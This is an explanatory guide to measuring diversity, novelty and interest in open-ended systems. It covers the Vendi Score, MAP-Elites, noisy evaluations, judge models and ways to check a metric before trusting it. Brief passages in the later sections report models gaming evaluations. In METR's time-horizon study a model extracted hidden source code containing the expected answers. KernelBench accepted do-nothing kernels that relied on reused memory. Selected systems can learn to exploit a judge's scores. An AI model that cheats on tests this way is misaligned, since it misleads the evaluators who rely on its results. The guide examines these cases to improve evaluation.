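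The table also shows that the Vendi Score depends heavily on the similarity function. Changing the similarity from 0 to 0.5 nearly halves A's score for the same artifacts. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to skills that software agents teach themselves, which also requires someone to decide what makes two skills alike. As with the behaviour descriptor, the evaluator should choose the function before seeing the results and perhaps repeat the calculation with a second one.

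Sample size also affects the score. A sample of 50 artifacts can't score above 50, however diverse the run is. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of artifacts, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

### Objections to the Vendi Score, and some alternatives

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, ask what any diversity measure ought to do when the number of artifacts stays fixed. They settle on three requirements:

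- **Monotonicity:** if some artifacts move further apart and none move closer, the score should rise.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a distinct artifact with a duplicate of another should lower the score.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in distance should not make the score jump.

None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. Their counterexample for the Vendi Score has three points on a circle, at 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians. Moving the third point 0.1 radians further from the others should increase diversity, but the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916.

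The cause is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and is negative when they are more than 90° apart. Two artifacts in exactly opposite directions have a similarity of −1 and a Vendi Score of 1, the same score as two identical artifacts. In the counterexample, the third point is moving towards the opposite of the first. A similarity function that is never negative avoids this problem, but others remain. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, all the similarities are positive, yet turning one artifact into a duplicate of its neighbour raises the order-2 Vendi Score from 1.76 to 1.79 (they give the logarithms, 0.564 and 0.584). They found a similar fault in the Leinster–Cobbold measure.

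Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that do meet the requirements, but both are NP-hard to compute and so impractical for large sets. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a faster one for artifacts that are points in ordinary Euclidean space. They place a mound of volume 1 over each point and measure the total volume the mounds occupy, counting any overlap once. For two points a distance r apart, the result is

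1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the distance at which two artifacts start to count as different. The score is 1 if the points coincide, 1.45 if r = σ and 1.98 if r = 10σ. Ban and colleagues prove that the measure meets all three requirements in this setting, where the Vendi Score still fails them. They can compute it exactly in up to three dimensions and approximate it quickly in more.

However, duplicates add nothing to the volume. The 91 identical artifacts in B form a single mound, so if the ten kinds are far apart, A and B both score almost 10. Geometric Kernel Diversity is better understood as a form of richness that accounts for the distance between kinds, so an evaluator who cares about balance needs a different measure.

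These violations can also be small. The Vendi Score in the circle example fell by only 1.3%, so we also need to know how often such measures rank real collections wrongly. Su and colleagues tested 21 of them on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They built sequences of five datasets, with 10,000 items in each dataset, and changed only variety, balance or disparity within a sequence. The datasets for variety, for example, covered 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the correct order, where 1 is perfect.

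Six measures reached at least 0.9 on all three components on simulated points, with little variation between random seeds, but no measure did so on sentences from Wikipedia. Averaged over the components, Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, scored highest on the sentences at 0.88, and the Vendi Score scored 0.77. No measure responded to one component alone. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular choice, scored about half as high on the sentences as on the simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

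Some of the drop may come from the data, since about 18% of the sentences checked weren't about their assigned topic. The embedding model mattered too. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. A model trained to recognise writing style couldn't detect diversity of meaning at all. Before trusting an embedding, an evaluator can run a small version of this test on artifacts from the system that differ in known ways.

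The size of a difference in diversity matters as much as its direction. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* compares two ways of selecting patterns, with 50 trials of each, and measures diversity as variance in a learned space. The variance rose by 0.91%, from 1.093 to 1.103. The paper presents this statistically significant difference as confirmation of greater diversity, but the difference is tiny. Variance is also a poor measure of the number of kinds. Artifacts of only two kinds, split equally between the ends of a line, have three times the variance of artifacts spread evenly along it.

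### Novelty search

Diversity compares the artifacts in a set with one another, whereas novelty compares an artifact with what came before. Novelty search, an algorithm that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, selects for novelty instead of progress towards a goal. An artifact x gets the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, μ_i)

where μ_1 to μ_k are its k nearest neighbours in the archive (and usually in the current population too). The distances are between behaviour descriptors.

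Suppose the descriptor is where a robot ends up in a maze, and the archive holds robots that stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (9, 12). A new robot stops at (3, 4), at distances of 5, 4, 3 and 10 from them. With k = 3, its novelty is (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Once it joins the archive, a second robot that stops in the same place scores only (0 + 3 + 4)/3 = 2.33.

Averaging distances over the whole archive would reward robots for being at the edge of the maze. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show the effect with 16 points in a square of side 1. Placing four points in each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even 4 × 4 grid gives 0.71. With k = 1, each corner point would have a novelty of 0 and each grid point a novelty of one third.

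Su and colleagues recommend Chamfer distance, among other measures of variety. It is this score with k = 1, averaged over a set. If every program in a system like Tierra has an exact copy, every nearest-neighbour distance is 0, so the evaluator should remove duplicates first.

Novelty scores also depend on the units of the descriptor. A parasite of 45 instructions and a self-copier of 80 differ by 35 in length, but by only 1 on a yes-or-no feature such as whether they copy themselves unaided, so length would dominate the distance between them. When Michel and colleagues chose a varied subset of their Flow-Lenia simulations to rerun at larger scales, they first expressed each metric in standard deviations from its mean. This gives the metrics equal weight, which is still a judgement about how much each one matters.

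### MAP-Elites, coverage and QD-score

Novelty search can fill an archive with robots that fail in new ways. Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection that is both varied and good, and the most widely used is MAP-Elites, from Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. It divides the space of possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best artifact found so far in each cell:

1. Generate some random artifacts and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour descriptor.
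2. Pick artifacts from the grid at random and mutate them.
3. Test each offspring to find its descriptor and its fitness.
4. Keep the offspring if its cell is empty or if it beats the artifact already there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Imagine a grid for two-legged walkers in which the descriptor is the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The numbers are the distances walked, in metres:

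| Left foot on ground | Right foot: under 1/3 | Right foot: 1/3 to 2/3 | Right foot: over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1/3 | – | 4 | – |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Over 2/3 | – | 5 | – |

Coverage is the share of cells that contain a walker, here 5 out of 9, or 56%. The QD-score is the sum of the fitness values, here 27. If a new walker covers 5 metres and belongs in the cell whose current walker covers 3, it replaces that walker. The QD-score rises to 29 and coverage stays the same. If another walker then covers 2 metres and belongs in an empty cell, coverage rises to 67% and the QD-score to 31. A walker that covers 8 metres and belongs in the middle cell is discarded because it doesn't beat the walker already there, although it beats every other walker in the grid.

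The QD-score can't distinguish a varied archive from a good one. An archive of three walkers that each travel 9 metres would also score 27, with a coverage of only 33%. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses an archive profile, which sets a range of fitness thresholds and counts the cells that exceed each one. At a threshold of 8 metres, the original grid has one such cell and the three-walker archive has three. At 2 metres, the counts are five and three.

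Negative fitness causes another problem, because filling an empty cell with a negative value lowers the sum. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), which evolves robot bodies, avoids this by rescaling fitness so that the worst cluster of designs gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaging over 40 clusters. For the walkers, this gives 2/9, or 0.22. But the cell with 3 metres now contributes nothing, as if it were empty. Scores from different runs also aren't comparable if each run uses its own best and worst values.

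Coverage depends on the size of the cells. The same five walkers cover 56% of a 3 × 3 grid and 0.6% of a 30 × 30 one. Some cells may be physically impossible to fill, so nobody knows the maximum coverage.

For an open-ended system, the grid's worst limitation is that it can't show anything outside its own features. A walker that learned to carry a box would land in the same cell as an ordinary walker with the same footfalls, and would probably be discarded because it's slower. Once the grid is full, coverage stays at 100% whatever new behaviour the system produces. Adding a feature later and rebuilding the grid works only if the run also saved the discarded artifacts. Algorithms such as AURORA learn the features from the data instead, but the learned space can change during a run. Early and late scores are then comparable only if both are recalculated in the same space.

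Coverage is also weak evidence of diversity when the system was designed to increase coverage. Michel and colleagues report that their search covered significantly more of a space of metrics than random search did. This shows that the search works, but it was designed to cover that same space. Greater variety in features that played no part in the selection would be stronger evidence.

### Lucky evaluations

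MAP-Elites tests each artifact once and keeps the highest scorer in each cell, so noise inflates the archive's scores. Suppose every walker that lands in the middle cell averages 9 metres, but each trial is equally likely to come out exactly right, 2 metres too high or 2 metres too low. After ten such walkers, the cell has about a 98% chance of showing 11 metres. A walker that scores its true average of 9 metres then can't replace the one recorded at 11, even though the two are equally good.

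Noise in the descriptor inflates measured coverage too. A walker with an erratic gait may land in a different cell on each trial, so a few near-identical offspring can fill several cells. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) describes how artifacts in the wrong cells reduce true coverage and how artifacts with lucky evaluations displace truly good ones.

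An evaluator can correct for this by testing the final archive again. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) re-evaluate every artifact many times, take its median fitness and descriptor, and place the artifacts in a new grid called the corrected archive. They then calculate coverage and QD-score from this grid. The QD-score loss is the drop in QD-score as a share of the original. In the middle cell above, the median would be 9 metres, so the loss would be (11 − 9)/11, or 18%.

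Earlier studies had used 50 re-evaluations, which Flageat and Cully call arbitrary. They compared counts from 16 to 16,384, found that the error had settled by about 512, and used that number. Re-evaluating every cell in a full grid of 1,024 this many times takes 524,288 extra trials, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real robot.

They then compared seven algorithms on four simulated tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Each algorithm ran ten times on each task at each of four settings (256, 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 trials per generation), for 1,120 runs in total. Fixing the number of trials keeps the comparison fair, because an algorithm that tests each newcomer eight times can test only an eighth as many newcomers as one that tests each once.

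Standard MAP-Elites had the worst QD-score loss, so an evaluator who relied on the original archive would have overestimated it the most. On the two-legged walker, its corrected QD-score was lower than that of a version that only tried new random controllers, without mutation (p < 0.01). Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar artifacts until one gets a lucky score, whereas random controllers have fewer chances to do so.

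Testing every new artifact several times did surprisingly poorly, and at the smallest budget it was worse than standard MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully think that it rejects fragile early walkers whose descendants would have become reliable. Admitting new artifacts and reassessing them later worked better. Deep-Grid, which keeps several artifacts in each cell and lets new ones replace any of them, did best on three of the four tasks. On the ant, the hardest task, two algorithms that retest the whole archive in every generation did best.

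Retesting also shows which behaviours are repeatable. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* estimates the probability that an artifact lands in the cell that contains its average behaviour, and sums these probabilities over the archive. A walker that lands there in 60% of trials adds 0.6 to the total instead of 1.

Even a corrected archive can misplace an artifact that behaves in two distinct ways. If a robot veers left in half its trials and right in the other half, its average direction is straight ahead, so it goes into the cell for moving straight, which it never does. Flageat and Cully acknowledge this problem and leave it for future work. In the meantime, an evaluator can keep the individual trial results and check whether they form more than one cluster before averaging them.

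## Use a trained model to judge novelty and interest

Every measure so far depends on features that someone chose in advance, and those features can leave out what a person would notice at once, like the box that a walker has learned to carry. But nobody can watch a million walkers. From 2023 on, several groups of researchers have handed the job to a judge model, a trained model that scores the novelty, quality or interest of artifacts. (Language models can also sort a run's logs, which is a different task.)

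### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual justification for this approach. An agent that trains on an endless supply of tasks needs a way to choose among them, and it isn't enough that a task is learnable. An agent that can stack two boxes can also learn to stack them an inch to the left, then two inches, and so on. People see that such tasks are pointless, but "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define, let alone measure. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so *OMNI* uses one as a "model of interestingness" instead of a written definition.

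A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also uses a language model to invent the tasks and write the code for their environments. For each new task, the system retrieves a fixed number of the most similar tasks from the archive. A language model then judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them, for instance because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. This resembles novelty search, with a judgement in place of the average distance. Retrieval is necessary because the model can't process the whole archive at once. If the search misses an old task that is really the same as the new one, the model can't take it into account.

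In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to opinion pieces, short stories and poetry. Language models write the variants and rate their quality and diversity, so nobody has to write a formula for a trait such as how happy a story's ending is. In a grid that sorts stories by that trait, for example, a model might rate a new story's ending 0.8 out of 1 to choose its cell, then rate its quality for comparison with the story already there.

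### The ASAL open-endedness score

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, brought judge models to simulations such as Lenia. Their method, ASAL, uses a vision-language model, which turns both images and text into embeddings. To score a simulation, it embeds each frame, finds the most similar earlier frame and rewards low similarity:

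score(θ) = 1 − E_T[ max_{T′ < T} ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩ ]

Here θ stands for the simulation's rules and settings, z_T is the embedding of the frame at time T, and the angle brackets denote similarity, which is 1 for identical frames. (Kumar and colleagues minimise the average similarity, which amounts to maximising this score.) Suppose a simulation has four frames, with these invented similarities:

| Frame | To frame 1 | To frame 2 | To frame 3 | Highest |
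|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | – | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The highest similarities average 0.90, so the score is 0.10. Frame 4 looks quite unlike frames 2 and 3, but it counts as the least novel because it almost returns to frame 1. A simulation that keeps cycling therefore gets a low score. This is novelty search with k = 1, using the embedding as the behaviour descriptor and the earlier frames as the archive.

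Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in the family of cellular automata that includes Conway's Game of Life. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps and embedded 32 of the frames with CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The Game of Life, famous for its intricate patterns, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging because the scoring formula doesn't refer to the Game of Life. However, the top 5% contains about 13,100 rules, so the result is only weak evidence that the ranking is right near the top.

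The team also plotted how three of the rules move through CLIP's embedding space. The rule they had found by comparing raw pixels converged, while the one found with CLIP kept spreading out, even further than the Game of Life. But they had selected the CLIP rule for its novelty in that same space, so it was bound to do well there. In another experiment, they searched for varied sets of Lenia patterns and flocking simulations. CLIP seemed slightly better than another vision model, DINOv2, and both seemed much better than raw pixels, though the team judged this by eye.

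The score also misses anything that appears and disappears between samples, because it uses only 32 of the 2,048 frames. It can miss a small new organism in one corner too, since the organism may hardly change the frame's single embedding.

### ASAL++ and a difference of 0.003

ASAL can also search for a simulation that matches a written prompt. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, built on this with ASAL++, in which a second model keeps choosing new targets:

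1. A person supplies a starting prompt, such as "a caterpillar".
2. The search adjusts a Lenia simulation so that CLIP rates its frames as similar to the prompt.
3. Gemma-3, a small model that accepts video, receives a recording of the result and proposes the next prompt.
4. The search resumes from the best settings found so far, and the cycle repeats.

Baid and colleagues tried two versions. In Evolved Supervised Targets (EST), the simulation only has to match the newest prompt, while in Evolved Temporal Targets (ETT) it has to match the whole list of prompts in order. They ran both from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps each, and calculated the ASAL score for every resulting simulation:

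| Method | Mean score | Change from first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| EST | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.004 |
| ETT | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |

They conclude that EST promotes greater visual novelty than ETT. On average, a frame's similarity to its nearest predecessor is 0.948 under EST and 0.951 under ETT.

Both methods started from the same nine prompts, so we can compare them prompt by prompt. EST scored higher on seven. The mean difference is 0.0032 with a standard error of 0.0029. The 95% interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.010, so the scores are compatible with no difference. Most of the mean difference comes from one prompt, "an extraterrestrial life", and without it the mean difference falls to 0.001. But nine prompts are also too few to show that the methods are equally good. If the true difference is 0.003 and results vary this much between prompts, we would need about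 60 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

To find out whether a score difference of 0.003 matters, an evaluator could show people pairs of simulations with known score differences and find the smallest difference they notice. Running a larger experiment wouldn't answer this question.

EST's gain of 0.009 between the first and last rounds is stronger evidence, though a t-test on the nine gains gives a p-value of about 0.05. The comparison also favours the last round, because it builds on 16,000 optimisation steps and the first round had 2,000. Running plain ASAL on one prompt for 16,000 steps would be a fairer baseline.

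The bigger problem is that the score measures novelty within a single simulation, whereas much of the appeal of EST is how much changes between rounds. In one EST run, a purple glider had vanished by the second round, and later rounds looked nothing like the early ones. ETT's rounds were more coherent but sometimes got stuck. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated "fragment" in the last four rounds. Comparing each round's simulation with those of all earlier rounds would have tested the claim more directly.

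Lenia is a hard case. Kumar and colleagues had left it out of their own search for open-endedness because early experiments suggested that novelty is difficult to sustain there.

### Vision-language models play Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let visitors breed pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the site produced mutated offspring. Visitors could also publish a result for others to breed from. By about 2016 the archive held thousands of images, including faces, insects and cars, although nobody had set a goal.

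Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent looks at 100 images from the archive and either branches from one or starts from random pictures. It then picks parents from 15 images at a time, and after 20 generations it publishes one image. Separate copies of the model rate the published images from 1 to 5. The team ran each version for 2,000 sessions and repeated it with six random seeds. They compared the archives on four measures:

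- **Semantic recall** is how well the archive depicts 1,824 common objects, judging each object by the image that matches it best.
- **Visual coverage** starts from 100 images chosen to be far apart. Equal spheres grow around their embeddings until every image in the archive is inside one, and the final radius is the score.
- **Semantic coverage** applies the same method to one-sentence captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
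- **Tree balance** is how evenly the images' family tree branches.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents with no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Agents with ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
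| Agents with 25% random selections | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The random and human rows make the other numbers much easier to read. On semantic recall, the default agents got 78% of the way from random choices to the human archive. On visual coverage they got only 3% of the way. They could find recognisable things, in other words, but kept publishing variations of the same ones. (Tree balance doesn't work as a scale of this kind, because random choices score highest.)

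The family trees also differ. One human-bred car descended from a face, an eye and a frog. An agent-bred car descended from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, mostly in much smaller steps.

Replacing a quarter of the agents' selections with random ones raised both kinds of coverage without reducing recall, but replacing more reduced recall. Agents did much better with a memory of one previous step, the default, than with no memory. A ten-step memory was worse, and several of those runs filled up with near-photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Coverage recovered when agents had a memory of the whole session, but the team had also told those agents to explain how each publication was new, so the longer memory may not be the reason.

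Giving agents different personalities, written by a language model, helped most. Each session drew a personality at random from a pool. With a pool of ten, agents tended to stay in their own parts of the archive. One agent looking for the colour of terracotta published many nearly identical reddish squares. Pools of 100 and 1,000 raised coverage substantially.

The 1,000 personalities even matched the human archive on semantic coverage. But 10–20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were fine-grained, uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, which hardly appeared under other settings. Earle and colleagues found that these patterns had by far the highest semantic coverage. They compare the patterns to adversarial images, pictures that cause a model to detect things that aren't there. They suggest captioning the same image several times and measuring how much the captions vary.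 A clear picture of a car should get much the same caption each time, so widely varying captions would be a warning.

The human figures also come from a single archive, so we can't tell how much they would vary if people built another one. Using agents in place of visitors is not cheap. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* estimates in an appendix that a run of about 10,000 images with full memory costs around $10,000, or about a dollar an image.

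### How well do judges agree with people?

If a judge model stands in for people, its scores should agree with theirs, but few studies have checked this. Bradley and colleagues asked people to rate the texts and report strong agreement with the language models' feedback. Earle and colleagues compared the archives by eye and propose future user studies.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of human ratings, with 31,250 judgements of language-model responses to open-ended requests and 25 people judging each item. They found that language models, including those used as judges, matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when overall quality was comparable. This is worrying for open-ended systems because people are especially likely to disagree about something new.

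Some of this drop could be a statistical effect, though. Suppose the true quality of a set of responses has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If individual raters differ by 0.5 points, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.1, and a perfect judge's correlation with it would be √(0.09/0.10), or 0.95. If raters differ by 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.3 and the same judge's correlation would be √(0.09/0.18), or 0.71. An evaluator should compare a judge's agreement with the highest agreement possible on the same items. They can estimate that maximum by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages.

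An average also hides disagreement. A story that half the raters love and half hate can have the same average as one that everyone rates 3, but an evaluator looking for interesting artifacts would want to see the divisive one. It may be better to have the judge predict what share of people would rate a story highly.

The best argument for judge models is that they only have to pick out interesting artifacts better than hand-written features do, not agree perfectly with people. That seems likely for pictures and stories, but an evaluator can only confirm it for a particular system by having people rate a sample of its artifacts, including some that the judge scored low.

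### A judge that never learns

Most judge models stay the same throughout a run, however much the system changes. For the ASAL score, this means no simulation can keep scoring well forever. If embeddings were directions on a circle, at most six could all be at least 60° apart, so by the seventh frame, some frame would have a similarity above 0.5 to an earlier one. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which allow far more well-separated directions, but still a finite number. Longer runs will tend to score lower, so evaluators should compare runs using the same number of frames.

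A good reply to this objection is that a frozen judge, like any fixed measure, keeps early and late scores comparable. The novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues even requires an observer that has stopped learning. A frozen model can also receive new information. The judge in *OMNI-EPIC* compares each task with the current archive, so its judgments can change as the archive grows even though the model doesn't. However, a frozen judge can't test learnability.

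Replacing the judge with a newer model during a run isn't clearly better than keeping it. When Earle and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the archives got worse, and the agents often fixated on mushrooms. It makes more sense to keep the original judge for the whole run, then rescore the saved artifacts with a newer one and report both sets of scores.

### Blind spots shared by judge and generator

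When a model judges artifacts generated by a similar model, it may miss the same things the generator does. In the Picbreeder replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions used to measure semantic coverage. This may partly explain why the meaningless patterns scored so well.

Using a judge from another company might not solve this. Jiang and colleagues also report that different language models give similar responses. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

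Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They asked 15 newer models from three companies for metaphors about time and found no second main group. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, a weaver in 13.6%, and many other comparisons less often. They also show that high similarity is a poor sign of sameness, since 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and says that its comparison with random pairs of responses is not a matched baseline.

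Schaeffer and colleagues examine three results, none of which concerns judges, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the finding about divided raters. They also used a language model to label the responses when they counted metaphors, which shows how hard it has become to check one model without using another.

Models that write alike may still judge differently. A model that nearly always writes about rivers might still rate "time is a pickpocket" as more original. Faldor and colleagues rely on a similar point, that models often find it easier to evaluate a good solution than to produce one. This is a reasonable hope, but the grey patterns are a reason not to rely on it. Visual coverage, which uses a different model from the captions, was also highest with 1,000 personalities, so a second model didn't expose the problem. Earle and colleagues noticed it by looking at the images. Evaluators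 should also look at the highest-scoring artifacts, especially since a system selected on a judge's scores can learn to exploit those scores.

### Scores that nobody can explain

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues, who developed MSPD as a physics-based alternative to neural scores, object that these scores produce results without principles. Nobody can trace how CLIP's millions of parameters produce a score.

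An evaluator can still find out what affects a score. Kumar and colleagues searched for a caterpillar in Particle Life, a simulation of coloured particles that attract and repel each other. They varied one setting at a time and measured how much CLIP's rating changed. The attraction between green and yellow particles affected the rating most, and it was critical for forming the caterpillar. Caterpillars appeared only in simulations with at least 1,000 particles.

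Another advantage of the ASAL score is that each frame's novelty depends on a single earlier frame, so an evaluator can put the two side by side and decide whether they look different. Language models can also give reasons for their ratings, as the Picbreeder agents did in a sentence or two, but Earle and colleagues treat these reasons as a guide that may be wrong. Agents with too much in their context sometimes mixed up the positions of images or misdescribed what they showed.

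## Test whether a metric can be trusted

An evaluator can test a metric without knowing exactly how it works, much as a laboratory checks a balance by weighing objects of known mass. The evaluator needs to check whether the metric measures what it is supposed to, and whether it still does so once the system selects artifacts for scoring well on it. A metric can pass the first test and fail the second, because the highest-scoring artifacts are often the ones it measures least accurately.

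### Known-answer tests

For a system like Tierra, an evaluator can build four inputs with known answers:

- **Pure noise:** fill every program with random instructions.
- **A repeating cycle:** take ten snapshots from a real run and replay them in the same order many times.
- **A run without selection:** use a neutral control.
- **A stalled run:** switch off mutation halfway through, so that no new programs can appear after that.

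The right answer depends on what the metric is for:

| Input | New kinds that last | Structure in each artifact | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | About zero | About zero | High for code, low for behaviour |
| Repeating cycle | Positive in the first round, then zero | The same in every round | The same in every round |
| No selection | About zero | A baseline, which may rise | A baseline |
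| Stalled run | Zero after the stall | Flat | Flat or falling |

The correct score for random programs depends on what the metric measures, and it isn't always zero. Their code varies widely, so a measure of code diversity should score them high, but nearly all of them do nothing useful when they run, so a measure of behavioural diversity should score them low. A stalled run can also stay diverse for a long time, so high diversity is not evidence that anything new is appearing.

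If the metric already subtracts a neutral control, the evaluator needs a second control with a different seed for the third row, because subtracting a control from itself gives zero however bad the metric is.

Some familiar measures fail one of the tests in this table. Compressed size is highest for noise, and the MODES measure of change stays positive forever in a system that repeats the same cycle. Both can still be useful, but an evaluator shouldn't treat compressed size as a measure of structure or MODES change as a measure of novelty.

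A metric that always returned zero would pass many of the tests in the table, so the evaluator also needs an input that should score high. The evaluator could, for example, plant a known innovation, such as a parasite, in the record of a stalled run and check that the novelty score rises when the innovation appears. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues did something similar when they tested MSPD on blobs that split into groups.

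Even widely used benchmarks can fail simple checks. KernelBench tests how well language models write fast kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of an incorrect kernel that KernelBench graded as correct. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revision of the benchmark and lists common exploits, including kernels that do nothing and rely on the test reading reused memory. Submitting an empty kernel, which should fail, would have been an easy known-answer test.

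When nobody can construct a suitable input, people can read a sample of outputs and supply the answers themselves. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a study of models that solve maths problems with images, checked its automatic scorer against about 340 answers read by hand. One trained model's score had seemed to collapse to 6.9% on a test set, but the scorer had failed to recognise how the model wrote its final answers. Training had changed how the models phrased things, so the scorer's errors differed between models. This problem is especially likely with open-ended systems, whose later artifacts may look nothing like the ones the scorer's designer had in mind.

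The same study used guessing as a control. Guessing could reach at most 8.7%, so it could not explain the trained model's 48.9%.

### Vary the descriptor, the seed and the sample

A conclusion should also hold if the evaluator had made other reasonable choices in reaching it. The simplest check is to recalculate the metric with a second behaviour descriptor and see whether the same run still scores better.

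The next check is to repeat the run with new random seeds. Suppose two versions of a system average 0.42 and 0.46 over five runs each, and runs of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03, so the difference of 0.04 could easily be chance.

A single run can be very unrepresentative. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a new version if it scores higher than the current best. In the main run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Two more complete runs accepted only two and four. All three runs improved the agent, but someone who saw only the first would overestimate how many rewrites the next would accept.

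To test whether a metric depends on sample size, the evaluator can recalculate it on half of the artifacts and then on a quarter. If the score keeps changing, as richness does, the evaluator can only use it to compare samples of equal size.

The rules for handling doubtful cases matter too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

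| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Publishing all three was still much more informative than publishing only the standard one, because readers can see that the result depends mostly on the rule.

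The last check is whether independent measures agree. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the history of thermometers as an example. Early thermometers disagreed, and their makers learned from this that they needed a more reliable liquid. The paper recommends combining several methods because no single instrument is perfect. Its argument comes from other sciences rather than from tests on AI systems, but it applies well to open-ended runs, where nobody has a perfect reference.

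Agreement between two measures is informative only if they could have disagreed. Two novelty scores that use the same embedding will share that embedding's errors. Two complexity measures can also agree only because both rise with length, as happened with the assembly index and compression. The evaluator should compare measures built on different features, using artifacts of similar size.

### What selection does to a score

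Even a metric that passes all these tests is subject to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Part of the effect is pure statistics. Suppose that every candidate has a true value, such as how useful a program really is, and that

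score = true value + error

The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric is reasonably good, since it is right on average and its correlation with the true value is 0.71.

Now take the best of 1,000 candidates. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the best score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The expected true value of a candidate with a given score is

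score × σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

where σ_T² and σ_E² are the variances of the true values and the errors. They are equal here, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, or 2.3. The other 2.3 is luck. Nobody has cheated, and the metric is no worse than before. The winner simply tends to be a candidate that is both good and lucky.

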